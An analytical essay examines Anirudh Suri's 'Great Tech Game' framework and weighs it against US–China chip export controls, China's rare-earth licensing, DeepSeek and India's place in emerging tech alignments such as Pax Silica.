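# Anirudh Suri on the US–China technology rivalry and the forming of tech blocs

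## Who is Anirudh Suri, and what is the "Great Tech Game"?

Anirudh Suri is an Indian venture capitalist who writes about technology and foreign policy. The "Great Tech Game" is his name for the present era, in which control of technology shapes the economic and political power of nations, much as control of farmland, sea routes and factories did in earlier eras. The phrase plays on the Great Game, the nineteenth-century contest between Britain and Russia for influence in Central Asia. Suri used it as the title of a 2022 book and later a podcast, and he has since framed most of his writing about the US–China rivalry and India's place in it around the idea.

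### An investor who writes about geopolitics

Suri is managing partner of India Internet Fund, which invests in young technology companies and has offices in India and the United States. He is also a nonresident scholar at Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of an American foreign-policy think tank. Carnegie India's *Anirudh Suri* lists earlier work for the Indian government, McKinsey in New York, Goldman Sachs in London and the China Institute of International Studies in Beijing, the research institute of China's foreign ministry. He also studied Mandarin in Beijing. His government job was policy adviser to the minister of state for communications and technology, according to Jio Institute's *Anirudh Suri*. He has founded two startups, including a service for finding products in nearby shops.

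The podcast had reached 54 episodes by May 2026. According to the programme notes to *The Great Tech Game Podcast*, Suri made its recent "AI Futures" series with India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, as a prelude to the AI summit that the government held in New Delhi in February 2026. So he has money in Indian technology and a working relationship with the ministry that regulates it.

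Suri's work as a venture investor matters when reading his policy advice. In an *Innovation Street* column for Open Magazine on India's 2025 budget, he called a new state fund of 100 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) for startups very timely. The government would put the money into venture funds, which would then invest it. Suri noted that this would help homegrown venture firms, many of which had raised capital from an earlier round of the scheme. He doesn't say in the column whether his own fund was among them, though the magazine's author page does disclose his connection to India Internet Fund. He may well be right that Indian startups rely too heavily on foreign capital, but he makes his living from the kind of domestic venture investing that the new fund would support.

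### Four games, each feeding the next

In *The Great Tech Game*, Suri (2022) set out to identify what lets a nation succeed when technology dominates. The Indian edition has 556 pages. According to chapter lists that readers posted on Goodreads, the book has sixteen chapters in five parts: the history of earlier "great games", the digital economy, geopolitics, the rules for technology firms, and the effects on society.

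The book begins with a historical argument that the rest of it depends on. In a Carnegie Endowment summary of a panel discussion of the book, research intern Nahum Narayanan lists four games. In the agricultural game the prize was surplus food, which allowed a society to become larger and more complex. In the trading game power lay with whoever held the narrow points through which goods had to pass. The industrial and colonial game brought the western European powers to the top. The fourth game is the present one, and its prize is technology itself. In a favourable review for the Pune International Centre, also titled *The Great Tech Game*, Yash Gupte names the fields that matter now as artificial intelligence, quantum computing, biotechnology and semiconductors, and says data has taken the place that oil once held.

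The number of eras is not fixed at four. *‘The Great Tech Game’ for supremacy*, a review in the newspaper The Tribune, treats agriculture and trade as one game that began around 10,000 BC, followed by colonisation and industry from 1500. Suri's own first chapter is titled "The Great Agri and Trade Game". The exact count matters little, but the variation shows that historians choose where to divide the eras.

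Suri also holds that each game has influenced the one after it. Narayanan reports the claim without the reasoning behind it, but the book's chapter on the telegraph, excerpted in Scroll.in, offers a possible example, in which Britain's strength in the colonial game helped it win an early technology game. In the late nineteenth century Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables. By Suri's figures, it owned 24 of the roughly thirty ships able to lay them, and a single British company made between half and two-thirds of the cable. Britain also controlled the latex that insulated the wires, a tropical raw material that an empire was well placed to secure.

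British governments then encouraged other countries to run their cables through or near British territory, where Britain could control them in wartime. They also built a separate network, the "All Red" routes, that touched only British territory. As early as 1866, a parliamentary committee had warned against relying on any single foreign-controlled line to communicate with India. In August 1914, a day after declaring war, Britain cut Germany's cables, which stayed out of service until the war ended. After seeing this, the United States began to lay the foundations of its own network, which Suri says helped support its later rise. Given this history, he finds it unsurprising that China is building a "Digital Silk Road" of cables and networks abroad.

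The excerpt leaves out the best evidence for his reading, an episode that clearly shows how control of a network can turn into power. Germany had lost its own cables and had to send messages over other countries' lines. In January 1917, British codebreakers read one proposing an alliance with Mexico against the United States. The publication of this message, the Zimmermann telegram, helped bring America into the war.

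The excerpt also contains a warning for whoever owns the network. France and Germany resented depending on British goodwill, so they subsidised their own cables, and all the great powers sped up the development of radio, which needed no cables. Suri writes that the race to escape British control deepened the suspicion between the powers before 1914.

### Chips, chokepoints and export controls

The nearest present-day equivalent of the cable network is the supply of advanced computer chips, which are needed to train and run AI systems. The difference is that no single country owns it. An American company such as Nvidia designs a processor for an AI data centre, working out how to arrange billions of tiny switches on a piece of silicon with specialised software from a few firms, most of them American. Nvidia has no factory to make the chip, so it sends the design to a contract manufacturer,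 usually TSMC in Taiwan.

TSMC builds the chip in layers, repeating the same steps dozens of times. It coats a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it and etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can print with it. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Japanese firms supply much of the light-sensitive chemical, and South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the finished processor.

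Several of these stages are chokepoints, meaning that they have so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off from the supply chain. A stage is a chokepoint because there is no second seller and a newcomer would need years to become one, not because of high cost alone, which a rich buyer can pay. ASML and its partners, for example, spent about two decades turning extreme ultraviolet printing from a laboratory idea into a working product. Suri (2026) came close to this point in *Why India cannot afford to lose technological sovereignty* when he observed that Taiwan and the Netherlands had built strong niches instead of trying to master every technology, and that they keep a high degree of autonomy because the whole world needs them.

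An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or requires the seller to get a licence first. A country that controls a chokepoint can use such rules to put pressure on others. The rules can cover a type of product, a destination or a named customer. The United States also claims authority over some goods made abroad if the maker used American software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory does, so Washington can bar a Taiwanese manufacturer from supplying particular customers. It did so in 2020, when TSMC stopped making chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

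China also has chokepoints. StratNews Global's *The US-China Tech War And India’s Strategic Options*, which introduces an interview with Suri, discusses wider American controls on chips alongside Chinese controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. Either kind of control gives the targeted country a reason to build a substitute, as the cable monopoly once did for Germany and France. How quickly it can do so is harder to guess.

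### The five components

Suri judges whether a country can win by its talent, capital, technology, strategy and policy. In an interview about the book, StratNews Global's *India Must Be Early In Tech Innovation Waves Like BioTech, ClimateTech*, he said that India had plenty of talent and capital but lacked the other three.

Suri's list of five things a country needs to win at technology works better as a set of questions for a minister than as a scoring system. It is hard to use for ranking countries that are closer together, because Suri attaches no weights to the five and sets no threshold for having one of them. In that same interview, he counted capital among India's strengths but said that the combined bank balances of its hundred or so unicorns (private startups worth over $1 billion) would not match those of one large American technology firm. In his 2025 budget column, he described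 an Indian startup scene that had traditionally relied on money from abroad. Whether India has capital therefore depends on whether foreign capital counts, which the framework leaves open. The list is also somewhat circular, since it includes technology itself.

In *The Great Tech Game*, the reviewer Singh (2025) reports that Suri also ranks countries in four groups: players, such as the United States and China; rule-makers, such as the European Union; rule-takers, which use technology without steering it; and subjects, which depend entirely on others. The groups reflect countries' current positions, while the five components concern what might change those positions. Singh places India among the rule-takers, with a chance of moving up.

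### What reviewers made of it

Most published reactions are friendly, and several do little more than summarise the book. Gupte found it approachable and captivating. The Tribune's reviewer described it as five booklets in one coherent narrative and credited Suri with lightening a subject many people find tedious. On Goodreads, 74 of 131 ratings were five stars, and the most common complaint was the book's length. The endorsements in the publisher's announcement carry less weight. One is from Shivshankar Menon, a former Indian national security adviser whose own book Suri cites with approval.

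Khan (2022), in *Promises and Perils of Digital Transformation*, traced the book to Suri's background in finance and thought it might suit readers from that field. He called it a good overview of the new form of capitalism but said it does not go far into the surrounding debates. Singh, who otherwise praised the book, warned that technically trained readers would find some of the material on newer technologies, including generative AI, thin. He added that critics might think Suri too hopeful about state-led strategy, given how democracies make policy and how established businesses resist it. This last point matters for the five components because governments have to supply two of them, strategy and policy, and the value of telling governments what to do depends on how likely they are to do it.

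### Could evidence count against it?

Much of Suri's scheme uses "technology decides power" as a way to organize history rather than as a claim about how the world works. Ploughs, ocean-going ships and steam engines were technologies too, so technology played a part in all four games, and it is hard to imagine a great power whose rise could not be described in terms of it. The five components make the scheme even more flexible. By the late 1980s Japanese firms were selling about half of the world's semiconductors, yet Japan did not go on to overtake the United States. A defender of the scheme could explain this apparent counterexample by saying that Japan had the technology but lacked the strategy. If every technological leader that falls short must have lacked one of the other four components, no case can count against the theory.

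The cables cast some doubt on whether technology leads to power. Not Even Past's *To Rule the Waves* points out that Britain was already the leading economic, industrial and imperial power when it built them, and so had both the strongest motive and the best means to do it. On this account, Britain's power led to the cables, which then strengthened the empire and gave British electrical science its main market. Suri partly concedes the point when he writes that geopolitics and technology were shaping each other. That is sensible history, but it is a weaker thesis than the claim that technology is the prime mover.

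In his 2025 budget column, Suri made the testable claim that no nation, small or large, had become developed in the last century or two without becoming a "tech nation". Qatar and Kuwait seem to be counterexamples, since both grew rich on oil and gas and import most of the technology they use. Suri could answer that they are wealthy without being developed, but if "developed" comes to mean "technologically advanced", the claim is true by definition and gives India no guidance. The claim is much more plausible for a country of India's size with no comparable oil wealth per head, and a version limited to large countries would be worth defending.

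His narrower claims about foreign policy are also testable. *How Ladakh and Doklam played into US’ great tech game*, another excerpt from the book, argues that technology has joined security, trade, geography and cultural ties among the reasons states choose their allies, and that the choices of a few uncommitted countries could tip the contest between Washington and Beijing. Suri would be wrong if governments kept choosing partners for the old reasons, regardless of the chips, data or markets those partners offered.

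## How does Suri explain the contest between the United States and China?

In his book, Suri left open whether the Cold War is a good comparison for the rivalry between the United States and China, but he claimed that the two governments increasingly act as though they were in a cold war. He hasn't set out the whole case in one place. The book's passage on the "tech cold war" is based on the companies that each country shuts out, and his 2025 articles and interviews add chips, minerals and AI models.

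### Platforms

Suri says China had long kept American companies out before the United States adopted its own strict measures against Chinese companies. He gives no examples in that passage, but China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and Google stopped running a censored search engine on the mainland in 2010. Chinese firms such as Baidu and Tencent then had the world's largest population of internet users largely to themselves.

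The American response began with curbs on Chinese telecom equipment, which *Heads you win, tails I lose*, in India's World, dates to 2017–18. Officials first talked about hidden backdoors in equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and only later about who would lead in 5G. The United States then turned to apps. In 2024 Congress told ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business or lose access to the country, and a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the business in January 2026.

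Suri has the sequence right, but his sentence makes the two exclusions look more alike than they are. Beijing wanted to control what its citizens read and give its own firms room to grow, while Washington said it feared spying. Exclusion is also a fairly mild measure, because a company that loses a market loses revenue and data but can keep building its product for other markets. Denying a rival the parts it needs is much harsher, and the United States has tried to do that to China's whole AI industry since October 2022.

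### Chips, and a yard that kept growing

Suri's account of the chip contest comes from an April 2025 interview and is known mostly from the interviewer's paraphrase. According to StratNews Global, a trade war had become a contest over critical technologies, American controls had gone beyond the policy of "small yard, high fence", and China had responded by tightening its control of rare earths. "Small yard, high fence", a phrase associated with President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, meant strict controls on a few technologies with military uses and ordinary trade in everything else.

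The US export rules of October 2022 had a loophole from the start. A chip was off limits to China only if it crossed two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Washington think tank CSIS, explains in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a chip from 2017. But Nvidia designs its processors so that it can disable faulty parts after manufacture by blowing tiny electrical fuses. It used the fuses to slow the connections of its A100 chip to just below the threshold, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result to China as the A800. A slowed version of the newer H100, the H800, followed.

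Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not fix it until October 2023. In those twelve months or so, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China passed $9 billion, although that figure includes chips with little use in AI.

US export controls then expanded much as Suri's interviewer described. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, added high-bandwidth memory, without which an AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. In January 2025 it restricted which chip designers could order advanced chips from contract manufacturers such as TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) made clear that a firm with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it operates.

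Other rules cover chipmaking machines, so that China cannot simply make its own chips. No extreme ultraviolet machine has ever gone to China. American tools for etching and inspecting silicon are harder to police, because the United States bans the sale of some of them only to particular buyers or for particular uses. Sources told Allen that two little-known Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such tools after promising to make only older kinds of chips. The tools then went to SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, in a sale that closed in early 2025.

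### The chip that both governments blocked

US export controls stopped widening steadily about three months after Suri's interview. Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the tighter limits of 2023. *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, by Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, describes what happened to the chip in 2025. The Trump administration banned it in April, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion in unsold stock, and allowed it again in July after lobbying by the company and trade talks with Beijing. China then told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying it, citing possible backdoors. By August Nvidia had asked its suppliers to suspend production.

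Washington loosened its controls further in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review. The rules limit a chip's total processing performance, which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. The main ceiling in the 2023 rules was 4,800. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800. The new limit is 21,000, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), and an outside laboratory must confirm that each chip model falls below it. The US government also takes 25 per cent of each sale.

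In April 2026 the US commerce secretary said that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China because Beijing would not let companies buy them, as Amit Kumar and Satya Sahu report in *From Chips to LLMs*. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. The licences would have allowed up to 750,000, or 75,000 for each of ten approved buyers.

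In mid-November the United States also moved to stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad that they could not buy at home. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes the practice. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the administration was divided over how to regulate overseas chip sales.

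Suri's comparison to the Cold War fits this episode poorly. In the Cold War, the West withheld technology that the Soviet Union badly wanted. Here, the US government changed its mind twice within four months, and China rejected the goods, presumably to keep a market open for Huawei's chips.

### Rare earths

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these elements, including the dysprosium and terbium used in strong magnets for electric cars and missiles. Licensing is more flexible than a ban because officials can slow shipments to one customer and speed them up for another without announcing anything.

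In October 2025 Beijing added five more elements to its export controls, along with processing equipment and some battery materials. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, copying a method the United States had long used for chips. Akbaruddin (2025) recounts in *US-China Trade War Has Turned Into A Full-Blown Siege* that Trump threatened tariffs of 100 per cent and new curbs on software exports. Trump then met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and China suspended the October measures for a year.

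AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that a two-month extension has moved the end of that pause to 10 January 2027. The pause never covered the licences of April 2025, which remain in force. China has also paused a 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that this second pause ends on 27 January and that sales to American military users are still forbidden.

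The 2024 metals ban fits the story of China answering chip controls in kind, since China announced it a day after the American memory rule. The rare-earth licences fit less well, because they came two days after Trump's sweeping tariffs of April 2025 and were mainly an answer to those. They may still have done more for China on chips than any direct reply. India's World cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who suggest that the rare-earth controls pushed Trump into freezing export controls a few months into his term. That is an inference from timing, but the H20 did come back on sale that summer.

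### What Suri made of DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) rated it roughly equal to OpenAI's o1, released the previous September. A month later, in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, Suri (2025) wrote that R1 had caused panic in the American AI sector, and treated it as another sign of an intensifying race between two "AI superpowers". In his March 2025 newspaper column, *Learning from DeepSeek, honing India's AI strategy*, Suri (2025) argued that DeepSeek had shown it could compete with ChatGPT at a much lower training cost. He found this encouraging for India, which prides itself on frugal innovation.

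DeepSeek's low published cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, and assumes 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. It leaves out the hundreds of experiments that came first, as DeepSeek said. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, which Allen cites, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company spent $1.63 billion on servers. An Indian startup would therefore need far more than $5.6 million to develop a similar model.

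### Do the controls work?

Suri has described how the controls affect India, but he does not appear to have called them a success or a failure. In the 2025 interview, he mentions higher prices and supply bottlenecks, as well as opportunities in chip design and rare-earth processing. His paper on India's AI strategy warned that new American limits might delay the country's purchases of AI chips. He doesn't conclude that the controls failed, though his praise of DeepSeek could be read as a hint that they had. His history of telegraph cables doesn't settle the question either, since Britain's monopoly pushed its rivals towards substitutes, but Germany still lacked an adequate one in 1914.

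The controls assume that denying China chips denies it computing power, and that denying it computing power denies it AI capability. Kotasthane accepts that the first assumption has held but argues that the second has failed. SMIC is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing while TSMC has reached 3 nanometres, and he credits the controls with delaying chipmaking by perhaps two or three years. But Chinese firms, he says, made up for weaker chips with plentiful electricity, large engineering teams and more efficient designs, such as "mixture-of-experts" models that use only some of their parameters on each query. As evidence he offers DeepSeek and its Chinese rival Kimi, Huawei's record research budget of 192 billion yuan (about $27 billion), and China's share of the world's AI researchers, which is roughly half. He would keep the limits on the best lithography machines and drop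 the limits on chips.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Huawei's research budget shows that the company survived, not that Chinese AI has kept up. DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s, slowed chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until the rules of October 2023 banned them. Because the United States had not yet blocked those chips, V3 can't show that blocking chips doesn't work. DeepSeek may also have trained partly on the answers of OpenAI's models, which no chip rule covers.

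Allen made the opposite case in early 2025. Every leading lab was already trying to improve efficiency, he wrote, so the controls did not cause DeepSeek's efficiency gains. DeepSeek's own chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the chip bans were his company's main problem and that Chinese firms needed two to four times as much computing power for the same result. And because TSMC could not make enough Nvidia chips to meet demand, each one withheld from China went to a buyer elsewhere, usually an American one. Allen still expected an American lead of no more than a year or two, and even that depended on preventing large-scale smuggling and keeping Huawei and SMIC from making a competitive chip in volume.

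His own figures show how hard both would be. Journalists had found eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million, while the bureau that enforces the controls had fewer than 600 staff to cover every kind of export. Huawei had used shell companies to get more than two million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a processor) from TSMC. Each of its Ascend 910C chips needs two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail in assembly, so Huawei had enough for around 750,000 working chips. A 910C has roughly 60 per cent of the performance of an H100 when running a finished model, and does rather worse when training one. At SMIC, only 16 of the roughly 80 dies on each silicon wafer worked fully. But SMIC planned to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If it used them all for Ascend chips, which Allen thought unlikely, it could make enough dies for 400,000 chips a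 month before assembly losses.

Neither condition has held well since. Kumar and Sahu report that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The alleged scheme is about three times the minimum combined value of Allen's eight networks. China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10 per cent in 2020 to 41 per cent in 2025. DeepSeek's V4, released in preview in 2026, runs on Huawei and other Chinese chips. Kumar and Sahu overstate this when they call it a move to a fully domestic system, since they also say that DeepSeek probably trained V4 on both Nvidia H800s and Huawei Ascends.

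They cite a Stanford estimate that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, down from more than 30 percentage points in May 2023. American companies have released much stronger models since then. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. The real gap is wider because the leading American labs have stronger models that they have not released.

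A lag of months is consistent with Kotasthane's argument, but it is also within the limit that Allen set in advance, so it doesn't show which of them is right. They disagree about what China would have done with unlimited chips. Allen thinks that with them, China might already be ahead. Nobody can check that, and his position is hard to refute because he can attribute any Chinese success to gaps in the chip restrictions.

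The controls do seem to limit how many users China can serve, which is easier to observe than what would have happened without them. Nvidia's current Blackwell chips have about three times the processing power of Huawei's best, according to Kumar and Sahu. Chips working together on a large model can spend up to half their time passing data to one another, and Chinese clusters have slower links between chips, so adding more chips helps less than it should. Kotasthane is probably right that the controls cannot keep Chinese labs from reaching the frontier. His advice to drop the limits on chips doesn't follow, because a country that can build a strong model may still lack the hardware to run it for a whole economy. The case for dropping them would be much stronger if a Chinese lab trained a leading model entirely on Chinese chips.

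## Is the world splitting into two tech blocs?

A tech bloc is a group of countries that share suppliers, standards and rules for technology and restrict those of a rival group. In his book, Suri does not go so far as to predict that the world will divide into two such blocs. In the excerpt on Ladakh and Doklam, he writes of an American "camp" and a Chinese one, but adds that the framework for future alliances is still uncertain. An episode of his podcast, *Navigating a Post-Globalized World ft. Rana Faroohar*, has a chapter titled "One World, Two Systems: A Bipolar Future". That phrase may reflect the views of his guest, a Financial Times columnist, rather than his own.

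Suri argues that the contest has moved to third countries. Because the United States and China each shut the other's companies out of its home market, they now compete in "digital swing states", countries not firmly tied to either power whose technology choices could shift the balance between them. He puts Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, India and Singapore at the top of the list, and names Africa, South East Asia, Eastern Europe and Central Asia as the contested regions.

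Suri thinks technology also affects which allies are worth having, and that a big digital market or a scarce raw material can now make a country attractive. He gives the example of Pakistan, which the United States once needed because it borders Afghanistan. The United States therefore stayed on good terms with both Pakistan and India, but India's market and its rivalry with China now make it a much more valuable partner. He adds that allies could contribute through their intelligence agencies, technology firms and even hacker groups, without necessarily spending more on defence. The United States has not accepted such contributions in place of higher spending, and in June 2025, under American pressure, NATO members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035.

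### Where the swing states come from

Suri credits the list to New America, a Washington think tank, where Tim Maurer and Robert Morgus worked on the idea in 2014. They were studying the contest over internet governance rather than the US–China technology rivalry. In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise a telecommunications treaty and disagreed over whether a United Nations agency should help govern the internet. China, Russia and 87 other countries signed the new text, which critics feared would give governments more control. The United States and 54 others publicly opposed it.

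New America's *Visualizing Swing States in the Global Internet Governance Debate* (2014) explains how Maurer and Morgus used that vote. They set aside most countries whose position was predictable, namely EU, OECD or Freedom Online Coalition members that had voted no and authoritarian states that had voted yes. They also dropped the least developed countries and those with fewer than two million people, which they thought too weak to sway a negotiation. Thirty countries made the final list. India qualified because it had voted with the United States without belonging to any of the three groups, and Mexico because it had signed the treaty despite being in the OECD. Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore, which had also signed, qualified by ranking in the top 15 on at least six of twelve indicators, covering areas such as internet access, civil society and willingness to cooperate with other states.

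In *The Digital Deciders*, Morgus, Wollbright and Sherman (2018) later expanded the list to 50 countries. According to their methodological *Appendix*, they scored each country on internet freedom, political values, participation in internet diplomacy, international influence and reliance on the internet. Suri doesn't say which version his top five comes from.

Neither version measures what Suri uses it for, because none of the indicators records whose chips, cloud services or phone networks a country buys. Maurer and Morgus's contest, as they explained in Time, was between visions of how to run the internet, and their "swing states" had not decided which to support. A government can censor the internet or leave it open whether it buys American equipment or Huawei's. Suri's five are plausible targets for both powers because most are large and all trade with both, but the New America scores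 don't show that they are undecided about suppliers.

### India as the China of the 1970s

Suri's main example is India, which he describes partly from firsthand experience. Around 2014–15, Chinese technology companies became some of the largest investors in Indian startups. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant, for example, bought into the payments company Paytm in 2015. Indian founders began visiting China instead of Silicon Valley and came back amazed at the scale of what they saw. They pitched their companies to investors as Indian versions of Chinese firms. For a while, he says, it seemed that India's alignment in technology might change.

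In 2017 Indian and Chinese troops faced each other for more than two months at Doklam, a plateau that both China and Bhutan claim. In June 2020 a fight in Ladakh killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese ones, and India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. Suri doesn't claim to know whether these border clashes pushed India towards the United States or India's drift towards the United States provoked them, but he concludes that India had moved "quite deep into the US camp". He ranks this with Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger's success in bringing China over to the American side in the 1970s.

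The resemblance is real but limited. China then, like India now, was the poorer neighbour of America's main rival, had much in common with that rival, and had recently fought it on a disputed border. Befriending such a country gives America's rival a second front to worry about.

But Nixon's opening to China was not an alliance, though Suri calls it one, and it soon helped Washington make a deal with the Soviet Union. Nixon went to Beijing in February 1972 and to Moscow in May, where he signed the first agreements limiting the two sides' strategic nuclear weapons. If India is in China's old position, it should worry about becoming a bargaining chip between Washington and Beijing. The comparison also leaves out trade. China had little commerce left with the Soviet Union by 1972, whereas India's electronics industry depends on Chinese parts. And American officials know that China used its access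 to American markets and know-how to become the rival that Washington now wants India's help against.

Suri also cautions India to think hard about how the alliance would affect its strategic autonomy, meaning its aim of working with all the major powers while making its own decisions. He says India should be ready for alignments to shift again, "as they inevitably do". This caution fits poorly with his description of India's move as decisive, and it has proved more accurate than that description.

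### Washington ranks the world

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which set how freely nearly every country could buy American AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost without limit, while China and other adversaries could still buy almost nothing. Each remaining country could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice as many after reaching an agreement with Washington. American cloud companies could get blanket permission to build data centres in most countries in this last group, but they had to keep at least half of their total computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one of them.

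The rule built a licensing system around the idea of swing states. It grew out of a deal with the United Arab Emirates in which the technology company G42 gave up its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took on Microsoft as a partner in exchange for Nvidia chips. That deal took months to negotiate, and American officials wanted a way to make many like it at once. Suri's account predicts this sort of behaviour well.

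Suri's account does less well on India's position. Three years after his book placed India deep in the American camp, the United States put the country in tier two of its AI Diffusion Framework, along with almost two dozen NATO members. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the predominant Indian view at a Carnegie India meeting in April 2025 was that the rule would hold back data centres and model development in the country. The practical harm was probably smaller. Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* points out that the cap was far above what Indian buyers wanted. The institution was more concerned that investment and talent would move to tier-one countries, and that many governments would feel forced to align with the United States or China, as in the Cold War.

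The previous administration's rule was the nearest thing to an official map of tech blocs. The Trump administration repealed it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. One of its reasons was that giving dozens of countries second-class status would have harmed relations with them when the US wanted to win them over. The Carnegie Endowment had recommended keeping the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland better.

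### Pax Silica and China's alternative

The next American scheme, Pax Silica, invited countries to join instead of ranking them. The US-led group aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF (2026), the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories. These include the EU, on whose behalf the European Commission signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

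India was not among the first signatories of the Pax Silica declaration and joined on 20 February 2026, the last day of its AI summit. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, notes that the declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once. He reads it as part of an effort to spread American technology and contain China's. The declaration appeals to India because it promises trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, with no licensing requirement so far. These terms are much better than those of tier two.

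Whether Pax Silica is a bloc depends on what it requires of its members. They share some suppliers, but India was running its AI on Nvidia and Google chips before it signed. They have also begun to share rules. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries have signed a separate statement favouring growth over strict AI regulation. By ITIF's count of 35, at least ten of those countries have not joined the Pax Silica supply-chain group.

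Restrictions on the rival are the weakest part. Bhandari expects that if India keeps Chinese firms out of its AI supply chains, it will do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's telecom equipment. Bhandari also expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. Takshashila Institution's *India Formally Joins the Pax Silica* (2026) said the scheme had many announcements but little policy that anyone could carry out. By June it had at least one practical project in view, a programme for partners that ship AI goods through Panama, according to The National (2026). Desai, in *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework*, describes India's new position as "selective technological alignment", which seems about right and is well short of joining a bloc.

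In July 2026 China launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 signatories, to promote cooperation and help write rules for AI. Kapoor and Saad, writing in the Economic Times that month, thought it made AI blocs more plausible, mainly because China can offer cheap models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.87 per million output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces), against $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's parameters are also public, so a country can run the model on its own machines and adapt it.

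But that last feature works against blocs. An Indian hospital that downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on Nvidia chips does not depend on a Chinese company to keep it running, as a user of a Chinese cloud service would, and Beijing cannot switch the model off. Kapoor and Saad concede that many countries may mix technologies in this way. They still expect blocs because the superpowers keep tightening their controls, though the record on that since 2025 is mixed.

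### Old quarrels and new deals

In an April 2025 interview, Suri was confident about US–India technology ties but warned against complacency. StratNews Global paraphrases him as saying that strategic alignment, shared talent and geopolitical urgency would keep up the momentum even if a new administration slowed things down.

Within months the two governments had fallen out. In *Why Technology Alliances Matter*, Kuehn (2026) attributes this to American tariffs, India's purchases of Russian oil and Donald Trump's claim to have brokered a truce between India and Pakistan. Work on technology at the political level stopped abruptly. By late August the United States was charging tariffs of 50 per cent on many Indian goods and 19 per cent on Pakistani goods. These rates are hard to reconcile with Suri's view that technology had made India far more important than Pakistan.

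US–India relations recovered in February 2026. On the 6th, the two countries announced a trade framework in which Washington agreed to lower its tariffs and drop the penalty for buying Russian oil. India joined Pax Silica two weeks later. Suri was right that the underlying ties would last. Microsoft, for example, pledged $17.5 billion for AI and data centres in India despite the political tensions. But trade, Russia and Pakistan determined when the governments could work together on technology. Technology may have become a reason for choosing an ally, as Suri says, without yet outranking the older ones.

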